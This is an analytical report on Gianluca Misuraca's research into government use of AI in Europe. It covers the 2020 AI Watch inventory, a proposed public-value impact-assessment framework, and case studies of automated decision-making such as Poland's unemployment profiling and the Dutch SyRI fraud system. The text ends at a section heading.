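# Gianluca Misuraca on assessing the impact and risks of AI in public services

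## Misuraca's work at the European Commission and the first inventory of government AI, 2018–2020

Gianluca Misuraca is a researcher in digital government, the study of how public bodies use information technology and the effects of that use. According to his biography on the website of ICEGOV, a conference series on electronic governance, he was a Senior Scientist at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, from 2009 to 2020. In his last years there, he led its research on artificial intelligence (AI) in the public sector. He has since worked on training in AI for public services and on EU technology diplomacy. In his writing, much of it co-authored, he repeatedly claims that governments adopt AI without knowing what it does for citizens, and that they have to keep algorithms under control while relying on them to govern.

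In July 2020 Misuraca published an inventory of government AI with Colin van Noordt, a doctoral researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, as part of a Commission project called AI Watch. The systems in it vary widely. In Latvia a chatbot called UNA answers questions about registering a company. Police in Zurich have used software to predict burglaries since 2012, and in Warsaw an algorithm assigns children to nurseries.

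### AI Watch and the demand for evidence

AI became a formal concern of EU policy in 2018. On 10 April the member states, along with Norway and Switzerland, adopted a declaration of cooperation on AI. Fifteen days later the Commission published a strategy to strengthen industry and widen the uptake of AI, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. In it, the Commission also promised to monitor AI systematically, including its uptake and its impact on labour markets. Annoni (2019), who headed the unit in which Misuraca worked, quoted that promise in *AI Watch* when he presented the JRC's monitoring work.

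In December 2018 the Commission and the member states agreed a Coordinated Plan on AI, and the Commission launched AI Watch to monitor the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. The Commission explained that AI was developing so fast that policymakers were struggling to see where they could usefully intervene. The JRC ran AI Watch with the Commission's digital department, and Misuraca led the task on the public sector. According to the Commission's *AI Watch* page, the service ran until 2022. The European Court of Auditors later found that the EU's tracking of AI investment was not systematic.

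In its February 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission called it "essential" that public administrations, hospitals and transport services "rapidly begin to deploy" products that rely on AI. Little research supported this call. In *Artificial Intelligence in public services*, Misuraca and van Noordt (2020) cite a literature review by Desouza and colleagues in which only 59 of 1,438 articles from 2000 to 2019 dealt with AI in the public sector. They also argue that policy debate had focused on government as the regulator of AI, which they call governance "of" AI, and had neglected government as a user, or governance "with" AI. Their JRC research report carries a notice that it does not express Commission policy.

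Two terms from this period, public value and human-centric AI, are important to Misuraca's later work. Public value is what the public collectively expects from public services. Misuraca and van Noordt take this definition from the public-management scholar Mark Moore and use it to judge those services. Human-centric AI is AI designed to serve people, with humans keeping real control and responsibility. The European Commission made its case for human-centric AI in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which drew on expert guidelines under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

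### How Misuraca and van Noordt built the inventory

The team gathered cases between May 2019 and February 2020. They started from national policy documents, searched consultancy reports, datasets and public websites, and added cases sent in by member-state representatives. This produced about 400 initiatives. They then removed research projects with no prospective use in a public service and any system they could not confirm had ever been used or was still running. This left 230 initiatives from the 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland.

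The inventory included only cases backed by a government agency, so it left out health and transport applications that private firms offered on their own. It also left out email spam filters, which would have distorted the results because most use machine learning and nearly every public office has one.

Misuraca and van Noordt deliberately used a broad definition of AI. They described it as a special form of information technology that completes tasks "normally said to require human intelligence", and in practice they accepted whatever each administration regarded as AI. They classified every case by type of technology, purpose, depth of change in the organisation and value driver (the main goal behind the project). The purpose categories come from Engstrom and colleagues' study of the US federal government. The categories for depth of change and value driver build on Misuraca's earlier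 work with Gianluigi Viscusi.

### What governments were using AI for

Chatbots and similar assistants are the largest group, followed by systems for prediction and simulation. Misuraca and van Noordt count 51 and 36 cases of these in their text, but 52 and 37 in their tables. Only the table figures add up to 230.

| Type of AI | Cases | Of these, incremental or technical change only | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
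| Chatbots, digital assistants, recommendation systems | 52 | 34 | Answers on company registration, Latvia |
| Prediction, simulation, data visualisation | 37 | 22 | Burglary forecasts, Zurich |
| Computer vision, identity recognition | 29 | 18 | Satellite checks on mown grassland, Estonia |
| Expert and rule-based systems, algorithmic decisions | 29 | 11 | Nursery places, Warsaw |
| Language processing, text mining | 19 | 10 | Analysis of residents' tweets, Dublin |
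| Other machine learning | 17 | 12 | Social services, Czechia |
| Robotics, process automation, vehicles | 16 | 2 | Self-driving snowploughs at an airport, Norway |
| Knowledge management | 12 | 8 | Search of government data, Slovakia |
| Security analytics | 11 | 6 | Malware analysis, Norway |
| Audio processing | 8 | 4 | Detection of cardiac arrest in emergency calls, Denmark |

In the third column, a change is incremental or technical when an agency adds AI without clearly changing how the agency works, as with a chatbot with limited functions or a prediction that leads to no particular action. Misuraca and van Noordt put 127 of the 230 cases in this class. In another 58, the AI altered existing tasks or processes. They rated 42 as disruptive because the AI made a new kind of service possible, such as a benefit that people receive without applying. They rated three as radical because policy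 and governance practices changed on a large scale.

Of the systems in the inventory, 87 supported public services or communication with citizens. Another 47 were used for enforcement, such as detecting fraud and reading the number plates of badly parked cars. Agencies used 45 for internal management and 39 for research and monitoring. Only 12 helped to grant rights or benefits. Misuraca and van Noordt speculate that governments hesitate to give software this kind of discretion.

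In nine of those 12 cases the change was more than incremental, as it was in 34 of the 47 enforcement systems. Among the systems for services and communication, where chatbots are common, 54 of 87 brought only incremental change. So the typical entry in the inventory is a fairly harmless tool that changes little in the office using it, while the systems that decide on benefits or select targets for inspection tend to change more. One of the 12 was in the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, which received over 300 applications for social benefits a month. The inventory counts each system once, however much it is used, so Trelleborg's has the same weight as a chatbot that hardly anyone uses.

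The main aim of 157 projects was performance, meaning doing government's work faster or more efficiently. Another 49 aimed mainly at inclusion, such as easier access for people who struggle with the ordinary version of a service, and 24 at openness, such as giving citizens more information. People expect public services to be efficient, but they also expect fair access and a government they can scrutinise, and far fewer projects had either of these as their main purpose. These counts call for some caution because each project received a single value driver, while real projects often have several. A chatbot that cuts the workload of a call centre may also help someone who can only ask questions at night.

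### The survey of 18 countries

In January 2020 the team also sent governments a questionnaire, because an inventory of systems shows little of the policy behind them. Eighteen countries answered, and two thirds of them had set money aside for AI in government. The amount was often between 5 and 10 million euros, though France and Denmark each reported between 50 and 100 million.

Training received much less, even though Misuraca and van Noordt consider officials' ability to manage AI and understand its implications crucial to successful adoption. Seven countries had AI courses for their civil servants, and each spent less than half a million euros on them.

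Countries had made more progress in setting up institutions. Thirteen had at least one unit or team to promote AI in government, study its effects or prepare rules for it. Nine had an ethical framework, seven had some form of regulatory sandbox (a protected setting for testing systems before release), and three had guidance on buying AI. None had passed a law on AI in the public sector in the previous five years, and most planned to revise existing laws where necessary.

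Asked which policy areas mattered most for AI in their country, survey respondents ranked health first and education second, but the inventory has 41 cases in health and only seven in education. Some of that gap may come from the way the team found its cases, but it fits a pattern in which governments began with what was easy to automate. *Artificial Intelligence for the public sector* (van Noordt, Misuraca and colleagues, 2020) reports that education was again among the priorities at a February 2020 workshop in Brussels, where officials from about 20 member states discussed the early results.

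All the survey answers are self-reported by governments, so they are reasonable evidence of budgets and plans but much weaker evidence of results.

### Gaps in coverage

Misuraca and van Noordt did not draw a random sample, and they say repeatedly that the inventory is not representative. It has 19 cases from the Netherlands, 18 from Portugal, 16 from Denmark, 14 from Estonia, five from Germany and one from Greece. By their own table, the first four countries account for 67 of the 230 cases, or 29 per cent, though Misuraca and van Noordt call this a majority. The team depended on what each government chose to publish and could miss projects described only in the government's own language, so a country with a good English-language website looks more advanced under this method. The counts therefore don't show that Estonia's government used nearly three times as much AI as Germany's.

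Local government is thin too, with 70 cases, although the authors believe that cities were leading the experiments.

Because the definition of AI was loose, the search could miss a project whose owners called it "data science" and include systems that many computer scientists would hesitate to call AI. The Warsaw nursery system, as described, takes data from parents, calculates a score and allocates places, none of which involves learning from data. For these reasons, the inventory's percentages describe only the cases it collected, and it cannot be used to rank countries or estimate how much AI Europe's governments used. It is still good evidence that governments across 30 countries were trying out AI for a wide range of tasks.

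Later work enlarged the collection. *Artificial intelligence for the public sector* (van Noordt and Misuraca, 2022) continued the mapping of government AI in an academic journal, *Government Information Quarterly*. The JRC's own follow-up inventory reached 686 cases, according to slides from EuroGeographics (2023), but was still neither statistically representative nor suitable for comparing countries. The JRC stopped updating it at the end of 2021. Its successor, the Public Sector Tech Watch database, holds more than 1,600 AI cases, by the European Commission's count. A larger collection is less likely to miss a whole kind of use, but it does not correct selection bias, because a database that grows through what governments publish or volunteer will keep favouring those that do so.

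### Why a list of uses reveals little about effects

Even a complete inventory would not show whether citizens were any better off, because Misuraca and van Noordt inferred the value drivers from descriptions of the projects. The 157 performance cases are projects that aimed mainly at better performance, and it is unknown how many achieved it. Misuraca and van Noordt also estimated the depth of change themselves, and they admit that it was often unclear what a system had changed. Many of the projects were still pilots, and some may have closed since.

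An agency can also buy a system that its staff then ignore. Misuraca and van Noordt warn that productivity may fall if civil servants distrust the software and recheck all of its work. They also describe systems that find more social problems than the agency has the money or political approval to deal with. Developers usually test accuracy in controlled conditions, which do not reveal these problems. The case for AI's accuracy was also weaker than the enthusiasm suggested. Misuraca and van Noordt cite research in which some AI models predicted little better than a standard statistical method, simple logistic regression with only a few variables.

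Estonian farmers must mow or graze their grassland to qualify for certain subsidies. In one round, inspectors managed to visit only 5 or 6 per cent of cases, whereas software that analyses satellite images can check far more fields. An inventory entry is too short to show whether the software served the public, which would require a study of whether more farmers complied, how often the system wrongly accused someone, what it cost to correct those mistakes, and what would have happened with more inspectors instead.

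Misuraca and van Noordt accept most of this. They write in their summary that there is "little evidence" of social and economic impact so far. Yet they also claim there that AI, used responsibly, can "radically improve the operating methods of the public sector". Only three of their 230 cases are radical, so their own data give this claim very little support. It reads as hope, in a report that was also meant to promote the use of AI in government. To address the missing evidence, they propose a framework in the second half of the report for judging a system's likely effects before its introduction and its actual effects afterwards.

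## The 2020 framework for assessing the effects of AI in public services

Misuraca and van Noordt start from the view that AI has no impact by itself. They took this view from earlier studies of government computing, in which the main difficulties were social, organisational and political. An assessment therefore has to examine both the software and the agency using it. They sketched a way of doing this in eight pages of their 2020 report, along with a plan to test it.

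### From adoption to effects

The framework is a diagram that begins with an agency adopting an AI system. Adoption may change how the agency works, and the type of AI, the level of government and the policy sector influence how much. This change may improve the administration, the services or their value to society, but it may also cause unintended harm. Ethical rules and regulation apply throughout.

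Four conditions shape the result. The first is digital infrastructure, which includes usable data and systems that can exchange it. The second is organisational resources, which include money and skilled staff. The third is the development of digital government, meaning how far the administration has already moved its work online. The fourth is the development of digital society, meaning how ready people and businesses are to deal with the administration online. Misuraca and van Noordt think AI needs more attention to the quality, maintenance and sharing of data than earlier technology did.

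Two cases from their inventory show what can hinder the use of AI in public services. In Belgium, software helped the Child & Family agency choose which day-care services to inspect. In their account of a September 2020 workshop, van Noordt and colleagues concluded from this case that staff may reject a system that seems to replace their expertise. In Trelleborg, paper-based procedures and internal resistance limited how much the municipality could automate.

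The same month, van Noordt and Misuraca (2020) presented *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence technologies in public services* to an academic audience at the ICEGOV conference. The work was unfinished, as its subtitle, "towards an assessment framework", suggests. The paper has had some influence on research about cities. Munares Sanchez, Lucas and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Participatory Methodology to Assess the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence in urban contexts*, which combines a participatory process with a checklist for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group.

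According to Entsminger (2022), in *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, the pair's 2020 academic work also sorts the conditions for government AI into organisational, individual, innovation-related and environmental categories. The diagram has no separate box for individual conditions, such as an official's willingness to use a system.

### What a service should do and what it must not do

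Judging whether an effect is good or bad requires some idea of what the service is for. Misuraca and van Noordt propose four sources for that idea.

European values come first in the framework. The Treaty on European Union lists several, including non-discrimination, justice and solidarity, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds rights such as data protection. Surveys show that commitment to these values differs between countries and between groups within a country. Governments' AI strategies differ too. Entsminger lists 15 values from an earlier analysis of European strategies. There was consensus only on freedom, responsibility, and justice and fairness, while the other 12, including privacy, transparency and trust, were contested.

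Good administration is a more concrete source. The Charter gives people a right to it, including a hearing before an unfavourable decision and the reasons for it. Political priorities, the third source, appear in documents such as national AI strategies. These priorities vary between countries, perhaps because some have better data, more money or more skilled staff. Misuraca and van Noordt conclude that assessments need to be tailored to each country. That is sensible, but it makes results harder to compare across Europe.

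The last source is "negative requirements", their term for what an application must not do. A government might forbid discrimination by algorithms, or limit error rates or false positives (cases the software wrongly flags). Some of their examples are outright bans. A French law restricted software that predicts how judges will rule, and Belgium's police regulator refused to allow a trial of facial recognition at Zaventem airport. They also cite the court case over SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

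Negative requirements are the strictest part of the framework, because a system can be rejected for exceeding a single limit. For example, if an agency decides that its software may wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100 honest claimants, a system that flags 3 in 100 fails, however much money it saves. But Misuraca and van Noordt propose no limits and do not say who should set them.

### Four measures of public value

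At the February 2020 workshop in Brussels, officials and experts tried to design indicators for AI's impact. Many of them wanted to cover public value and wellbeing as well as economic effects, van Noordt and colleagues report. For public value, Misuraca and van Noordt turned to Faulkner and Kaufman, who had reviewed the research on measuring it and reduced it to four components:

- Outcome achievement is the extent to which a public body improves things the public values, such as health, employment or the environment.
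- Trust and legitimacy is the extent to which the public and key stakeholders trust the body and consider its activities legitimate, including whether they think it acts openly and fairly.
- Service delivery quality depends on whether users are satisfied and find the service accessible, convenient and responsive to their needs.
- Efficiency means getting the most benefit from the fewest resources, and it includes whether people think the body offers value for money.

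Misuraca and van Noordt planned to use these four measures to choose case studies. They intended to use another classification, by Twizeyimana and Andersson, for the outcomes in their model, and they do not explain how the two fit together. The four measures are still the report's clearest statement of what an assessment would look at.

To see how they might work, suppose a benefits office introduces a chatbot to answer claimants' questions and compares the year before with the year after. The figures in this example are invented.

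| Measure | Invented indicator | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome achievement | Eligible households that receive the benefit | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Trust and legitimacy | Claimants who trust the office to treat them fairly | 64% | 52% | −12 |
| Service delivery quality | Claimants satisfied with the answers they get | 68% | 70% | +2 |
| Efficiency | Enquiries handled within the target cost | 50% | 70% | +20 |

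If the four measures count equally, the overall score rises by 3 points and the chatbot is a success. If trust counts for half and the other three share the rest equally, the score falls by 2 points and the chatbot is a failure. The framework has no weights, so the office could use the first calculation to defend the chatbot and its critics could use the second to attack it.

Leaving the weights out is defensible, because how much trust to give up for a cheaper service is a political choice. But someone has to make that choice, preferably before the results come in, and a negative requirement would be one way to do it. If the office had decided in advance that trust must stay above 60 per cent, the chatbot would have failed however much money it saved.

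Comparing scores before and after also doesn't establish what caused the change. Suppose trust fell by 8 points at a neighbouring office that had no chatbot, perhaps after news of a benefits scandal, while its other scores stayed the same. The chatbot would then plausibly account for only 4 of the 12 points, and even the calculation that favours trust would show a gain of 2. Misuraca and van Noordt were aware of this kind of problem and considered adding a control group of interviewees who had worked on ordinary IT projects but not on AI.

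### The case against accuracy tests and cost-benefit analysis

Misuraca and van Noordt explain why they did not settle for simpler methods. They argue that controlled tests are a poor guide to effects, citing a review by Sadoughi and colleagues which found that AI systems for breast cancer were often less accurate in real life than vendors claimed. They expected accuracy to improve, and they saw getting public bodies to adopt and use AI as the more fundamental problem.

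They object that cost-benefit analysis, models of the whole economy and calculations of social return on investment all overlook why people and organisations want what they want, and how far they can act on it. In their view, an assessor has to understand the effects on individuals and organisations first and then scale them up. Standard models of how a technology spreads were also little help, because they need sales or investment figures that an emerging technology lacks.

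This argument works better against accuracy tests than against cost-benefit analysis. People will probably dispute the price an analyst puts on lost trust, but cost-benefit analysis still lets the analyst reach a judgment on the chatbot, which the four measures alone cannot do. Entsminger favours a public value approach but presents it as a supplement to cost-benefit analysis, a way to discuss what that analysis tends to ignore.

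In 2020 governments often lacked the data for either method. Van Noordt and colleagues record that a Slovak official at the September workshop said insufficient data made it difficult to determine the return on AI or its value to citizens. A Swedish official put the potential value of AI to Sweden's public administration at 14 billion euros a year, or 6 per cent of its costs. This estimate assumed that the administration used AI fully, and nobody had measured such a gain.

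### The planned test with TNO

The JRC engaged TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, to help turn the sketch into a working method. *Assessment of the use of artificial intelligence to support public services* (Van Veenstra, Bodea and colleagues, 2020) describes the project in three pages, and was presented at a conference that opened on 31 August. Misuraca and van Noordt were among the co-authors.

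At the centre of the plan was a behavioural model, meaning one that explains an agency's decisions by the expectations, pressures and resources behind them. Misuraca and van Noordt list four things on which adoption depends:

- whether government, civil society and business expect AI to bring benefits
- whether citizens, regulators and the private sector support its use
- whether there is enough money, knowledge and skill
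- whether old procedures and computer systems can accommodate it

A questionnaire would ask officials about their experience with AI, their motives and their willingness to use it more. Managers would recount what had helped or hindered the work. The team would combine the answers into numerical indexes and test whether willingness to adopt AI was related to its implementation and results.

The team planned to collect at least 30 completed questionnaires to check the instrument and run a first test of correlations. With only 30 responses, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the team could easily have missed weaker relationships.

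The next step was to build scenarios of how AI might spread through government and discuss them with experts and stakeholders. The team would pick the scenario that did best on the chosen targets, estimate its social and economic impact, and use the result to draw up a roadmap for introducing AI. It would also use at least 10 in-depth case studies to gather data and check the model's assumptions.

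Most of this effort went into explaining adoption. The respondents named for the questionnaire were officials and managers, although the scenarios were also meant to reflect consumers' opinions. Even if everything had gone to plan, the questionnaire would have produced more evidence about why agencies adopt AI than about whether citizens benefit from it.

### What became of the plan

The full test does not seem to have taken place, and there appear to be no published results from the questionnaire or the scenarios. According to van Noordt and colleagues, Misuraca told the second workshop on 29 September 2020 that work on the method was continuing. Commission staff closed the day by listing developing the method further among their next steps. Other researchers continued the work after Misuraca left the JRC.

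A year later, the JRC had a survey and interviews under way but no findings from the 2020 model. Molinari, van Noordt and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond pilots*, instead offered what they called a "first attempt" at a framework for evaluating AI's impact in government. They separate adoption, when an agency tries out a system, from implementation, when the system becomes a permanent part of its work. Many projects had been adopted but then ran into legal problems, biased recommendations or staff resistance, and agencies partly or wholly dismantled them. These projects would appear successful in an assessment that stopped at adoption. The 2020 plan included questions about implementation, but Molinari and colleagues gave implementation much more weight.

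The case studies came out in 2022, and there were eight instead of ten. Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues (2022), in *European Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector*, describe their selection as pragmatic. They chose cases with detailed information online and a contact person they could reach, and did not use the four measures of public value to choose them. For each case they interviewed at least one person who had worked on the project. Five of the systems were in use, one was in development, and two had stopped: a Greek system for choosing which travellers to test for COVID-19 and an Amsterdam system for spotting rubbish in the street. Tangi and colleagues wanted to learn what helps or hinders implementation, and they did not measure public value. Their interviews could not have measured it well, because people who build a system are not a reliable source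 on what its users think of it.

The roadmap also appeared in 2022, as the handbook *Road to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector* by Manzoni, Medaglia and colleagues. The 2020 plan was to base it on the modelled scenarios, but Molinari and colleagues later announced that it would start from their own policy recommendations.

Two members of the TNO team came closest to testing the 2020 model. In *A Public Value Impact Assessment Framework for Digital Governance*, Veenstra and Timan (2022) tried their own framework on three cases involving digital services for businesses and citizens. They argue that assessors must allow for a broad range of sometimes conflicting impacts and tailor indicators to each case. This suggests that trade-offs like the chatbot's are a practical problem, though it doesn't validate the 2020 model.

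A much larger survey followed in 2024, when the Joint Research Centre (JRC) questioned 574 public managers in seven EU countries. The European Commission's *AI adoption in the public sector* (2024) reports that expertise and organisational factors contributed most to the adoption of AI, which fits the importance of organisational resources in the 2020 diagram. However, the title of the JRC's study, *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers*, indicates that it is about adoption as managers perceive it, which is not evidence of benefits to citizens.

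Other researchers have not filled the gap. *Public Value-Driven Assessment of Trustworthy AI in the Public Sector*, a 2024 literature review, describes research on such assessment as "still in its infancy" and finds too little attention to citizen engagement. Bagheri and Dirksen (2025), in *Toward developing a Social Impact Assessment for AI in the public sector*, complain that existing methods are often top-down and focused on technical and ethical concerns. Meanwhile, the EU's AI Act has introduced its own legal impact assessments.

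### Perceived value and legitimate decisions

Misuraca and van Noordt propose to examine AI's impact as the public value perceived by the people who provide or receive a service. They concede in footnote 60 that citizens and businesses will probably have little insight into the role AI plays in a service, which undermines the idea.

Claimants can easily be asked about the chatbot, because they usually know when they are using one. But if the office also had software that decided which claims to check first, claimants would notice a delay without knowing that an algorithm had caused it. Those whose claims went through quickly would be satisfied even if the software was wrongly holding up other people's. Their answers would then describe the benefits office as a whole and provide little information about the AI.

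Perceptions are still useful. Trust is a perception, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people, and an office that has lost its claimants' trust has a problem even if its software works well. For outcomes and errors, though, an assessor needs evidence that does not depend on what people notice, such as the share of eligible households that receive a benefit or the number of decisions overturned on appeal.

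In *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), the legal scholar Neli Frost raises a deeper difficulty, although the argument is not aimed at Misuraca. Frost holds that the legitimacy of a public decision depends on how officials reach it. The public has no single view of its interests, so officials have to work out what those interests require by arguing with colleagues, responding to elected representatives and using practical know-how that no rulebook contains. This process lets unelected officials follow the public's changing and conflicting views, and it gives their decisions democratic legitimacy. Frost argues that machine learning is largely incompatible with this kind of knowledge and exchange. The problem would therefore probably remain even if engineers removed bias and made the models easy to explain.

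If Frost is right, a system could do well on all four of Faulkner and Kaufman's measures and still make decisions that lack legitimacy. A survey can find out whether people think a decision is legitimate, but not whether it is. The 2020 framework partly addresses this problem through its requirements for good administration, which cover how an agency treats people as well as what they receive. An agency could also prohibit software from refusing a benefit unless an official has examined the case.

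The objection matters much less for a chatbot that explains how to apply than for a system that decides who gets the money. It also depends on officials deliberating. Frost cites empirical research on how administrations work to show that officials can deliberate, but in a benefits office with thousands of routine claims, an official may apply a fixed rule in a few minutes without discussing it with anyone.

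## Accountability, trust and the risks of automated decisions, 2020–2021

Shortly before the inventory came out, Misuraca published the article *AI governance in the public sector* with Maciej Kuziemski, who had carried out case studies for the same project. Kuziemski and Misuraca (2020) describe a "tragic double bind" in which governments have a duty to protect citizens from harmful algorithms but are also tempted to use algorithms to become more efficient. Governments have "to govern algorithms, while governing by algorithms", and Kuziemski and Misuraca note that people disagree about whether anyone can do both.

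When a ministry uses a faulty automated system, the government that writes the rules also runs the software and keeps the savings, and citizens usually can't switch to another provider. A bank with a faulty credit-scoring system answers to a regulator that gains nothing from the bank's savings.

### Three cases: Canada, Poland and Finland

Kuziemski and Misuraca studied immigration control in Canada, employment services in Poland and personalised digital services in Finland. Université Laval's *Les effets de l'IA sur la gouvernance du secteur public*, a summary of their article, lists their interviewees as officials, service managers, public entrepreneurs and academics, with no mention of migrants or job seekers.

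Canada's immigration department has been developing a system since 2014 to sort applications by complexity, according to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. The Commission warns that software trained on past decisions will repeat any bias in them. If officers used to treat young Muslim men with suspicion, the system may flag them too, even if no one intends it. The Commission adds that outsiders cannot know how widely such tools are used, because governments do not advertise them.

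Applicants can ask a court to review a decision, but they are in a weak position. Non-citizens often have fewer legal protections and less money to defend their rights, according to a summary of *Bots at the Gate* (2019) by KM4S, a Canadian website about the settlement of newcomers. KM4S also notes that the immigration statute lets the department use "electronic means" without setting any specific rules for AI. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis, finds that automation is changing how the department reaches decisions, which affects what judicial review can achieve. Kuziemski and Misuraca see the Canadian system as a way of defining the political community, because it helps to judge who belongs in it.

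Poland's system is much better documented. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a member of staff interviewed the person at a computer. The software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, calculated a total and assigned a profile, which determined the help the person could apply for. People in the third profile could apply for very little. The job centres had been trying to become more efficient after the financial crisis, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

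Applicants did not know how the software calculated their scores or which answers the staff had entered. Some complained formally and others tried to game the system. Critics said the profiling discriminated against single mothers, disabled people and rural residents. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to take the matter to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that the law behind the profiling was unconstitutional, and the government dropped the system a year later. Kuziemski and Misuraca interpret the profiles as a ranking of citizens by whether they were a good investment.

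The Finnish case is the mildest. It is consistent with AuroraAI, a national programme that *Governing Ethical AI Transformation* (Leikas, Johri and colleagues, 2022) describes as an attempt to offer citizens tailored and timely services. Such a programme suggests services and refuses nobody, so there may be no decision to appeal against. Kuziemski and Misuraca were concerned that a government has to combine sensitive personal information to tailor its suggestions, and could later use that information for less welcome purposes.

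They conclude that even minor uses of AI can become tools for controlling citizens. This is convincing for Poland, where the profile limited what people could ask for. The Finnish case is much weaker evidence of harm, because the concern there is what a government might do with the data.

The Polish case also creates a problem for Kuziemski and Misuraca's claim that algorithms have properties, and side effects, that "rule-based programming lacks". By Université Laval's account, they treat AI, machine learning and automated decision-making as synonyms, but the Polish system added up points according to rules and needed no machine learning to deny people help. Most of the trouble came from the legal consequences of a score and the secrecy around it, both of which could arise with a paper form.

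Kuziemski and Misuraca want a common framework for evaluating AI in government, like the one in the 2020 report. They also stress the role of campaigners and academics in Canada and Poland, and argue for outside scrutiny when a government sets a system's goals, when it buys the system and when it deploys it. Panoptykon's success came at the last stage, after the software had sorted people for years.

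### Governance of, with and by AI

Misuraca developed the double bind in *Governing Algorithms*, a 2021 report for Digital Future Society, a Barcelona technology policy programme. He quoted it in *AI in the public sector*, a 2023 talk to Europe's mapping agencies, where he presented governance "by" AI alongside the 2020 report's governance "of" and "with" AI.

Misuraca insists that governance *of* AI must not let the technology override existing governance mechanisms. In governance *with* AI, he wants officials to extend their own abilities and remain in control. Governance *by* AI begins when human decision makers "surrender" to what he calls its "superhuman" capacities. He sees both the true power and the true risk of government AI in this third form.

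In the same talk, Misuraca warns that predictive algorithms wrongly flag some people and miss others, that they can intensify social prejudice, and that governments already use inaccurate systems to help decide who gets benefits. An official who treats a recommendation as advice may notice a mistake and can explain the decision to the person affected. If officials simply approve recommendations without judging them, the software can repeat one mistake in thousands of cases, whereas a careless official harms only the people he or she deals with.

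It is hard to tell from a system's design which kind of governance it will produce. GISWatch reports that many staff in Polish job centres treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The same software therefore led to governance by AI in some cases and governance with AI in others. A government that wants to avoid governance by AI has to study how its staff use the system.

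Misuraca does not reject governance by AI altogether. The name of his scheme, a "trilemma", suggests that governments must give something up, but he also asks how to govern AI "while governing with & by AI" and recommends "enabling" its superhuman power in a positive manner. He doesn't specify which decisions officials may safely leave to a machine. They can surely automate deadline reminders but not the refusal of someone's only income, and most of the difficult cases lie in between.

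Misuraca's four scenarios for Europe in 2040 vary by how strictly governments regulate digital technology and how much control citizens have over their data. The darkest is "private algocracy", or rule by private algorithms, which presumably combines weak regulation with passive citizens. He offers the scenarios as aids to discussion and attaches no probabilities to them.

### SyRI and the five lessons

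The Dutch government began using SyRI, short for "system risk indication", in 2014 to detect welfare fraud. Public authorities pooled their data about citizens and ran it through a risk model. The model looked for "unlikely citizen profiles" (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*) and flagged people for further investigation. The government introduced SyRI despite major objections from the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, its own legal adviser.

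The government kept the workings of the SyRI model secret. Opponents suspected that it used machine learning, while the government maintained that it only checked for discrepancies in the data. HIIG's *Siri's evil sister* (2021) reports that nobody could settle the question because the government did not allow a thorough enough investigation of the software.

The authorities used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods of cities such as Rotterdam, Eindhoven and Haarlem. Many of the residents had a migrant background, according to NYU Law's *How Runaway Algorithms Brought Down the Dutch Government* (2022). This choice would have been a problem even with an accurate model, because a government that looks for fraud only among poor people will find it only there, and its figures will then seem to justify looking there again.

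A coalition of civil society organisations went to court. The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost* recounts that the writer and lawyer Maxim Februari joined as a co-plaintiff and complained of a "paradox of openness", in which the government knew everything about its citizens but they knew nothing about it. The United Nations' special rapporteur on poverty also raised concerns about the targeting of poor areas. In the summer of 2019, Rotterdam's mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, stopped a pilot in one neighbourhood because it "went too far".

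In February 2020 the district court of The Hague ordered the government to stop using SyRI immediately. The judges relied mostly on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and on EU data protection law. They criticised the system's secrecy because it made SyRI difficult to monitor. DutchNews.nl (2020) cited an earlier newspaper report that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud in the four other areas where authorities had used it, despite intruding on thousands of people's privacy.

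OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* records that observers praised the ruling as pioneering because no human rights challenge had previously stopped a digital welfare system anywhere. The article's title expresses some doubt about what the victory achieved. That doubt seems justified, since Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes SyRI resurfacing in the Netherlands despite the ban.

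The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the cabinet resigned in January 2021, is easily confused with SyRI but involved a different system run by a different authority. The tax administration unlawfully demanded that about 35,000 parents repay all the childcare allowances they had received, according to a University of Antwerp summary. Machine learning also played a part in that scandal. Austria's employment service planned its support around a statistical forecast of each job seeker's prospects. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) links this approach to austerity. In Britain, an algorithm for awarding A-level grades during the pandemic caused a public controversy.

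Misuraca's talk contains five lessons for governments that want to avoid such outcomes:

- Beware of "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can do more or less everything.
- Be suspicious of ethical shortcuts, because a superficial approach may infringe privacy and data protection.
- Adopt a public value perspective and judge AI by how well it helps with the problems a government has to solve.
- Be ready for disruption, both in procedures and in how people think about their work.
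- Design new models of governance, including new ways to deliver services, manage data and make decisions with algorithms.

The first three lessons would have helped with SyRI. The government assumed that a risk model would find fraud, went ahead after its own advisers objected, and apparently could not show what the public had gained. But the lessons are too general to settle an argument inside a ministry. A minister in 2014 could have accepted all five and still approved SyRI, since fraud is a real problem and the system was a new way to manage data. A more useful lesson would specify when to stop using a system, for example if it has found no confirmed fraud after a year, or if the agency cannot let an outside expert examine it.

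### Officials who trust the software too much or too little

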